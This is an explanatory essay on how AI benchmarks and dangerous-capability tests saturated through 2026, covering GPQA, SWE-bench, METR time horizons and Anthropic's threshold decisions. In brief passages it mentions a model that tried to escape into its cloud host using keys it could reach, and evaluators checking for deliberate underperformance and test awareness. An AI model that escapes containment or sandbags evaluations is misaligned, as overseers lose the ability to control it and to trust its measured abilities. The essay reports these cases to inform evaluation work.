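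Before ChatGPT, even the small effort of tailoring a proposal was informative, because freelancers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a freelancer's chances as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs where the average price was about $149. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says "employers are receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes," which makes it hard to tell who is good.

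After ChatGPT's release, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and such proposals no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Among proposals written with this tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. Galdin and Silbert can't see who used outside chatbots, so they don't know how many proposals AI wrote in total.

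Employers also had an average of 63 applications to read for each job, up from 29. This alone could have made them read proposals less carefully, but it doesn't easily explain why tailored proposals stopped predicting good work. That fits the signalling theory much better. Employers changed their behaviour without anyone having to announce that the test was broken. Galdin and Silbert rated the later proposals only from March 2024 onwards, so the change came within about 20 months of ChatGPT's release, and perhaps much sooner.

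To find out who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the data before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without proposals. Employers hired freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. There were two main reasons:

- Freelancers' records on the site were a poor substitute, since they and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.
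- More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers had to choose mainly on price.

Average pay fell by 5% in the simulation. Employers as a group were no worse off, because lower pay made up for weaker workers. In the real data, the average winning bid also fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108. This only loosely supports the simulation's result, since AI could have made coding jobs cheaper in other ways.

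The hiring figures depend on two strong assumptions. The simulation treats proposals as completely worthless, and it gives employers no new way to judge applicants, such as a short test or a conversation. Galdin and Silbert also can't observe ability directly. They infer it from freelancers' prices and from how much effort they put into applying, on the assumption that abler people find that effort more worthwhile. I would therefore

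 treat the 19% and 14% as something close to a worst case for this market.

Experiments elsewhere have found smaller effects. In a study described by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good human-written letters. That helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can recognise them, and the markers at Reading could not reliably recognise human-written essays.

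*A proposal* reports that some employers who no longer trust cover letters and interviews are turning to graduates of elite universities, a criterion it criticises as measuring family wealth more than ability. Others rely on free-flowing conversation, although it cites 2022 research in which unstructured interviews had a correlation of 0.19 with job performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews. Shopify has expanded its internship programme from about 100 people a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. An internship lets the employer watch someone do the job, with AI, for months, but most start-ups can spend only a few hours on each candidate.

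## Benchmarks since reasoning models and agents

The models that broke Anthropic's take-home test also broke most of the public benchmarks that researchers had designed to stay hard for years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem in a long stretch of text before answering. Reasoning models broke benchmarks made of hard questions. From 2025 developers increasingly ran these models as agents, which use tools, search the web and correct their own mistakes over many steps, and the agents broke benchmarks made of long tasks.

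### Four benchmarks built to be hard

| Benchmark | Published | Best model at first | First large jump | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | o1-preview, September 2024: 73% | 94% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | o3, December 2024: 76% | 88%, with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025: 45% | 77% (February 2026) |
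| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | o3, December 2024: 25% | 94% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 9% | OpenAI's deep research, February 2025: 27% | 57%, or 65% with tools (April 2026) |

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not help much. Experts in a question's field got 65% right, while skilled outsiders got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 got 39%, closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to the experts' score. Ten months after GPQA's release, o1-preview scored 73% on the 198 questions that the designers trusted most, slightly above the PhD-level experts whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison.

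Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on those 198 questions in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% three months later. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is about five questions, and its standard error would be 2.5 points if the two sets of answers were independent. So GPQA can no longer show whether the newer model knows more science.

ARC-AGI requires almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although language models had improved enormously at nearly everything else over the previous five years. o3 then scored 76% within the organisers' spending limit and 88% with 172 times as much computation. The organisers published a harder version three months later, and models took eleven months to get from single digits to 77% on it. In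 March 2026 the organisers replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, on which frontier models initially scored below 1%.

FrontierMath has hundreds of unpublished problems, many of which take professional mathematicians hours or days. Six weeks after Epoch AI launched it, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two tests used different versions of o3 and different amounts of computation, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

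The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI intended Humanity's Last Exam to be the final broad academic test of its kind. They accepted a question only if the leading models then got it wrong. This guaranteed low scores at launch but gave little indication of how well the next model would do. Within two weeks, OpenAI's deep research agent tripled the best score, with web access. Nobody knows what a perfect test-taker would score, because some answers in the key may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

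### SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench, published in 2023, come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code, and the benchmark then runs tests to check whether the change works. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 tasks and published 500 of those that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. In August 2024 GPT-4o solved 33% of them. By November 2025 the record was 80.9%.

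OpenAI decided to drop the benchmark in February 2026 based on an audit of 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, for example because they required a function name that was not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features not requested in the report. Including other faults, 82 tasks failed the audit, although the developers had approved all of them in 2024.

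OpenAI also tested several frontier models for contamination, including models from Google and Anthropic. All of them could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks.

Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. When a test requires a particular function name, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a programmer who fixes the bug independently will probably choose a different name and fail. If the 82 flawed tasks rejected every independent solution, a model that had never seen the fixes could score at most 83.6%.

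In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 30 were flawed, the model must have passed about 50 other flawed tasks. The score doesn't show whether the tests accept more independent solutions than the audit suggests, the model guessed the missing details, or it had seen the fixes. The model also scored 78% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, while the model's predecessor scored 53%, so much of the improvement was probably real.

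### How common is saturation?

Famous benchmarks like these attract the most effort from developers. Akhtar and colleagues studied a wider range, starting with 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 different benchmarks. They kept the text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, format, authorship and known faults.

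Their saturation index depends on the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

$R$ is the gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. If the five models are tied, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. The effective number of questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the square root of the actual number. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would almost never count as saturated if the full number were used.

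For a benchmark with 400 questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 20. If the top model scores 94% and the fifth-ranked model 91%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points, $R$ is 0.36 and the index is 0.88. If they score 60% and 35%, the standard error is 15.3 points, $R$ is 1.64 and the index is 0.07. An index of at least 0.7 counts as highly saturated, so the benchmark is highly saturated in the first case but not in the second.

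Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated by this measure, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The exact count depends heavily on the square root. The same two examples come out very differently with other choices for the effective size:

| Top and fifth score, 400 questions | $n_{\text{eff}} = 1$ | $n_{\text{eff}} = 20$ | $n_{\text{eff}} = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 91% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
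| 60% and 35% | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues sorted benchmarks into five categories of saturation. When they changed the effective size, or compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, only 18% to 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

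The cut-off is also strict, because an index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of only 0.6 standard errors, while researchers usually accept a difference as real only if it is at least about two. A benchmark with an index of 0.3 can therefore be left out of the 29 even though its top five models are statistically tied. The index also doesn't measure how close the leaders are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated below it rather than saturated.

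### What makes a benchmark last?

The study's most surprising finding is that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Designers often keep questions private so that models can't train on them, but a private test can still become saturated if models learn to do the task.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of those four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and private benchmarks would then appear to do no better than public ones. The finding is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

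Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks did worse, but they also tended to be older. Fully synthetic ones did well but were too new to judge. Benchmarks with open-ended answers had no clear advantage over multiple-choice ones. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation is far from the everyday one. They give ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that lasted, even though the best score on its first version had risen from 5% to 88%, because the leading models still differed enough to rank.

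The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the study's summary implies. 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a statistical model that included all the properties together. Still, so many of the newest benchmarks were already saturated that age is a poor substitute for checking a benchmark's scores.

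Large benchmarks also appeared to last longer, but this is partly because the index falls as the number of questions rises, even if scores stay the same. With top scores of 94% and 91%, for example, it is 0.94 for a test of 100 questions, 0.88 for 400 and 0.52 for 10,000. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but once models can answer nearly all the questions, adding more of the same difficulty helps little because it leaves no more room for scores to rise. Akhtar and colleagues recommend harder questions as well as more of them, and advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

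### METR's tasks run out

A percentage can't go above 100, but task length has no such limit. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, used this to build a different measure. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting the curve

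$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that fit the model's results. The horizon is the point where $p$ is one half, which is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.69, for example, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

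The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

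When METR published the first version in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks behind the estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released a larger set:

| | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
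| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR had timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% range for that horizon | 1 h 50 min to 21 h | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The revision narrowed the range for the strongest model, but the upper end was still more than twice the estimate. The range stayed wide because a horizon depends on where a model starts to fail. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, there are too few failures to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of those long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

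Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for models that had already been measured. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It already warned in January that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice came about a month after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. METR says an evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, because staff must set up the model, run each task six times and check for cheating. It also skips some releases. As of 8 May, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

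METR published the replacement on 20 November, more than six months after the warning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have more than tripled between the warning and the new measurement.

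METR's staff had expected nearly this much. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, about a dozen of them gave, on average, a 68% chance that the longest time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They knew roughly how fast models were improving, but still needed most of the year to build tasks that could measure the improvement.

### What the horizon can and cannot show

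METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve was almost flat, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for models than a 3-minute one.

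Equal jumps on METR's chart can therefore represent different amounts of improvement. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's new curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the old method on all 12 measures they tried. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimates fell outside METR's original 95% range.

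This changes the account of progress in 2023 and 2024 more than the estimates for the strongest current models, whose horizons are far beyond the flat region. But a second flat region could exist among tasks of 20 or 50 hours, and nobody would know until there were enough tasks of that length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful, which many other critics question.

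They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than expected. If the attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every try at about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. METR therefore needed different tasks to fix its problem with strong models, since running the old ones more often would have done little.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats them as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but the horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months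 of progress, which matters a lot for judging whether models have reached a particular level.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially. This is a fair criticism of claims about the speed of progress in general, but it weakens the narrower claim that models now complete tasks that used to be too long for them less.

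People who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to this reading, and METR rejects it too. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so they resemble work for a new contractor more than an experienced employee's job. Models also do worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when automatic tests score it.

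Developers have also trained models hardest on the kind of task that METR can score. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check success immediately. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. A longer horizon on these tasks is weaker evidence of ability in work whose results take months to appear.

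### Open-ended tests and what they cost

One response is to keep writing longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, timing two people on every task would alone take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. GPQA's cost of around $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024. If tasks had to double in length every 3.6 months to keep up with the models, timing another 50 a year later would cost about ten times as much. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, which is not surprising given these costs.

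METR's November update also includes tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

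These tasks have plenty of headroom, but there are few of them, and each result takes up an expert's time. The experts may also disagree, or raise their standards as they see better work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators can therefore see that models are still weak at this kind of judgment, but can't say with much confidence when that will change. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, another attempt to test research ability directly, and reports that the early evidence points to "No".

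Companies can instead record how well models do the work employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

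In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's internal records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. He finds that real-world time horizons at an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

The size of the gap depends on the success rate, though. Judging from OpenAI's 46%, its horizon at 50% success is probably about two to four hours, which would make METR's 27 hours roughly 7 to 14 times as long, rather than 33 times. Both comparisons are rough because the models and tasks differ. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, so a better model's success rate may hardly rise if they give it harder work. Outsiders can't check the records.

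A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because chance decides when AI is allowed. METR ran one in early 2025 to measure AI's effect on working speed, which benchmark scores don't show. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial would tend to underestimate AI's benefit. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design. A real-world trial has no maximum score, but a better model can still break it by making people unwilling to work without AI.

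In mathematics, researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI now lists FrontierMath: Open Problems among its benchmarks. Training data cannot contain the answers to these problems, so a correct solution is strong evidence of ability. A failure is harder to interpret because no person has solved the problem either, so there is no human solving time to compare with. Each problem can also be used only once, because later models may learn the solution from the published proof.

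## Dangerous-capability tests that could no longer rule danger out

Developers use some of the same benchmarks to decide how much protection a new model needs. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do AI research by itself included the hardest problems from SWE-bench Verified, according to the model's *System Card* (2025), which describes its abilities and risks.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give serious help towards catastrophic harm, for example with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or automated AI research. Large developers have also published capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed.

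### What a low score can show

Evaluators can't test most thresholds directly, because they can't let people try to build a weapon with a model's help. Instead they use rule-out tests, made up of easier, harmless tasks that anyone capable of the dangerous task should also manage. If a model fails these, it very probably can't do the dangerous task either. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it might still fail at everything that makes the real task hard.

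Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold. Let $a$ be the chance that a model over the threshold scores low anyway, and $b$ the chance that a model below it scores low. After a low score, the chance that the model is over the threshold is

$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a + 0.8b}$$

With some invented values for $a$ and $b$:

| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of danger after a low score | After a high score |
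|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard enough and well run | 5% | 90% | 1% | 70% |
| Hard enough but badly run | 40% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Too easy | 1% | 10% | 2% | 22% |

Running the test badly makes a low score much less reassuring. On the easy test, a high score is very weak evidence of danger, because harmless models usually get one too. A low score would still be reassuring, but the evaluator would see one only about 8% of the time.

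Running a test well mostly means giving the model every chance to succeed. A model may refuse a task it could do, so Anthropic also tested versions of Opus 4.5 without safety training and counted the best score from any version. It also looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose or could tell it was being tested.

### Safeguards without proof

Until 2025, Anthropic could rule out that any model it released had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, defined as significant help to someone with a basic technical education. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. In a written planning exercise on biological weapons, people with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it applied the next level of safeguards,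 including filters that block requests for help with such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. It treated the model as "High" in biology, its label for models that could help a novice cause severe harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that this one could. In February 2026 it gave its first "High" rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution and without proof that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

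In these decisions, developers added safeguards because their tests could no longer clearly show that a model was safe, whereas previously they had added them when tests showed signs of danger. This is a sensible response to a test that has become too easy, since developers don't have to wait for a better one. However, the filters also block harmless questions from people such as biologists.

A precautionary rating also protects people only if the safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company had overlooked the gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and retroactively gave a worse rating to one category of chemical and biological risk.

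### Virologists, forecasts and the laboratory

Experts had expected models to take longer to become this good at biology. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The typical answer was 2030 or later. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, found that o3 had already reached that level. It scored 44%, while individual virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their expertise.

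The median expert in the survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model matched the virologists. By these estimates, the risk had already risen fivefold before the institute published the survey in July 2025. The experts thought that stronger safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring it down to about 0.4%.

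The 1.5% depends on whether a model that answers questions well can also help people in a laboratory. An uplift trial tests this by comparing how people with and without a model perform the same task. The research organisation Active Site ran a large uplift trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented part of a virologist's work.

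Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

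This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that the true effect on completion could plausibly be anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, which would nearly double the rate. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models had raised completion from under 7% to about 22%.

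The result was also out of date when it appeared in February 2026. The models were by then more than half a year old, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. A laboratory trial measures the danger more directly than a set of questions, but a low result can't rule out danger from a model built after the trial began.

A trial with novices is also of little use for judging whether a model has reached Anthropic's next threshold in biology, which is the ability to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. In an expert trial, Anthropic found that participants with Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those with earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that would have caused the protocols to fail. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold, but that this was "less clear" than it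 would like, partly because it knew little about how such programmes work. Much of that information is secret.

### From benchmark scores to a staff survey

In November 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could do the entire job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores in advance and could easily rule out the threshold for any model that scored below them. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for coding. None thought it could fully replace such a researcher.

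Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4.5 had only just reached the scores, and that solving short, well-defined tasks is far from doing a job for weeks. It also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In such a report, Anthropic argues that a model is unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. The old threshold would have required a similar argument, so Anthropic could meet that requirement without deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

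Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026. In a passage of the system card reproduced in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Anthropic wrote that most of the automated tests had reached their limit and "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the next level of autonomy. On one task, the model made a program run 427 times faster with a new harness, more than twice its result with the standard set-up. Anthropic had set the threshold for that task at 300-fold, which it considered equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. The standard result was below that threshold, so on its own it would have appeared to rule out a capability the model had.

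The rating now depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that the model had made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that the model could replace a researcher, but with so small a sample, that result is compatible with up to 17% of such employees believing it could. The employees could also all be wrong for the same reason, which a larger survey would not fix. They can judge what the model has already done for them more easily than what it could do with tools that nobody has built.

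METR (2026) reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's first general risk report, published that February, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such things, including the trial in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR also objected to the argument as a whole, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully replace any researcher. It still agreed that the risk was low, based on evidence that had appeared since the report.

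METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of Anthropic's other evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. Outsiders who doubted the survey therefore had little else to examine.

Anthropic rated some later models by comparing them with ones it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded that the model was no more capable than the company's best existing one. In July Anthropic used the same argument for Claude Opus 5, comparing it with Claude Fable 5. Rating models this way saves a lot of testing, and a model that can do nothing new probably adds little danger. But any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one. The comparison also needs tests on which a better model would score higher, and Anthropic had fewer of those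 left.

### Cyber tests in 2026

Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. Allowing many attempts is realistic, since attackers can try again, but it quickly pushes scores toward the maximum. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in 30 tries 96% of the time. Anthropic said that it could no longer use existing benchmarks to track progress in this area, although the model scored 66% on its first attempts at CyberGym, another benchmark, which would not normally count as saturated. Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it was unclear what score should have caused alarm.

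By the middle of the year this was a common complaint. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin had decided by the last quarter of 2025 that these benchmarks were "useless". Slater sells AI-run security testing, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but Anthropic had concluded much the same by February.

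The old benchmarks used staged puzzles or software flaws that someone had already found and fixed. In late June, Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark in which models have to carry out parts of an attack, such as reaching a restricted network. Slater wants tests to measure longer attacks in copies of real systems, including how much effort or money each attack takes. Cost has no ceiling, so it can still distinguish two models that succeed every time if one needs a tenth of the money.

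Realistic tests are also harder to contain. Slater said that his company had seen a model try to escape into the cloud system it was running on, using keys it had access to. Cutting the model off from everything would prevent this, but it would also make the test less realistic.

The US government had given federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Axios cited a Financial Times report that the standards might arrive several weeks early. Secrecy guards against contamination and lets agencies use sensitive material in the tests. However, while people like Slater can criticize public benchmarks, outsiders can't see how much headroom a classified test has, so they can't tell when it needs replacing.

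### Anthropic's research threshold, August to November 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic was using a different threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The second condition depends on the pace of progress across the company, so no test of a single model can rule it out.

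| Date in 2026 | Who | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2, and the risk is low |
| 26 October | Anthropic | It may recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
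| 9 November | Anthropic | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold by itself |
| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August statement came in a 186-page risk report, in which Anthropic also revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to a story carried by Webull, Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

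METR staff first reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on 20 October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment itself. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

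If low capability is the main reason to think that models are safe, the speed at which capability grows matters a lot. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying this with access to Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. For comparison, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

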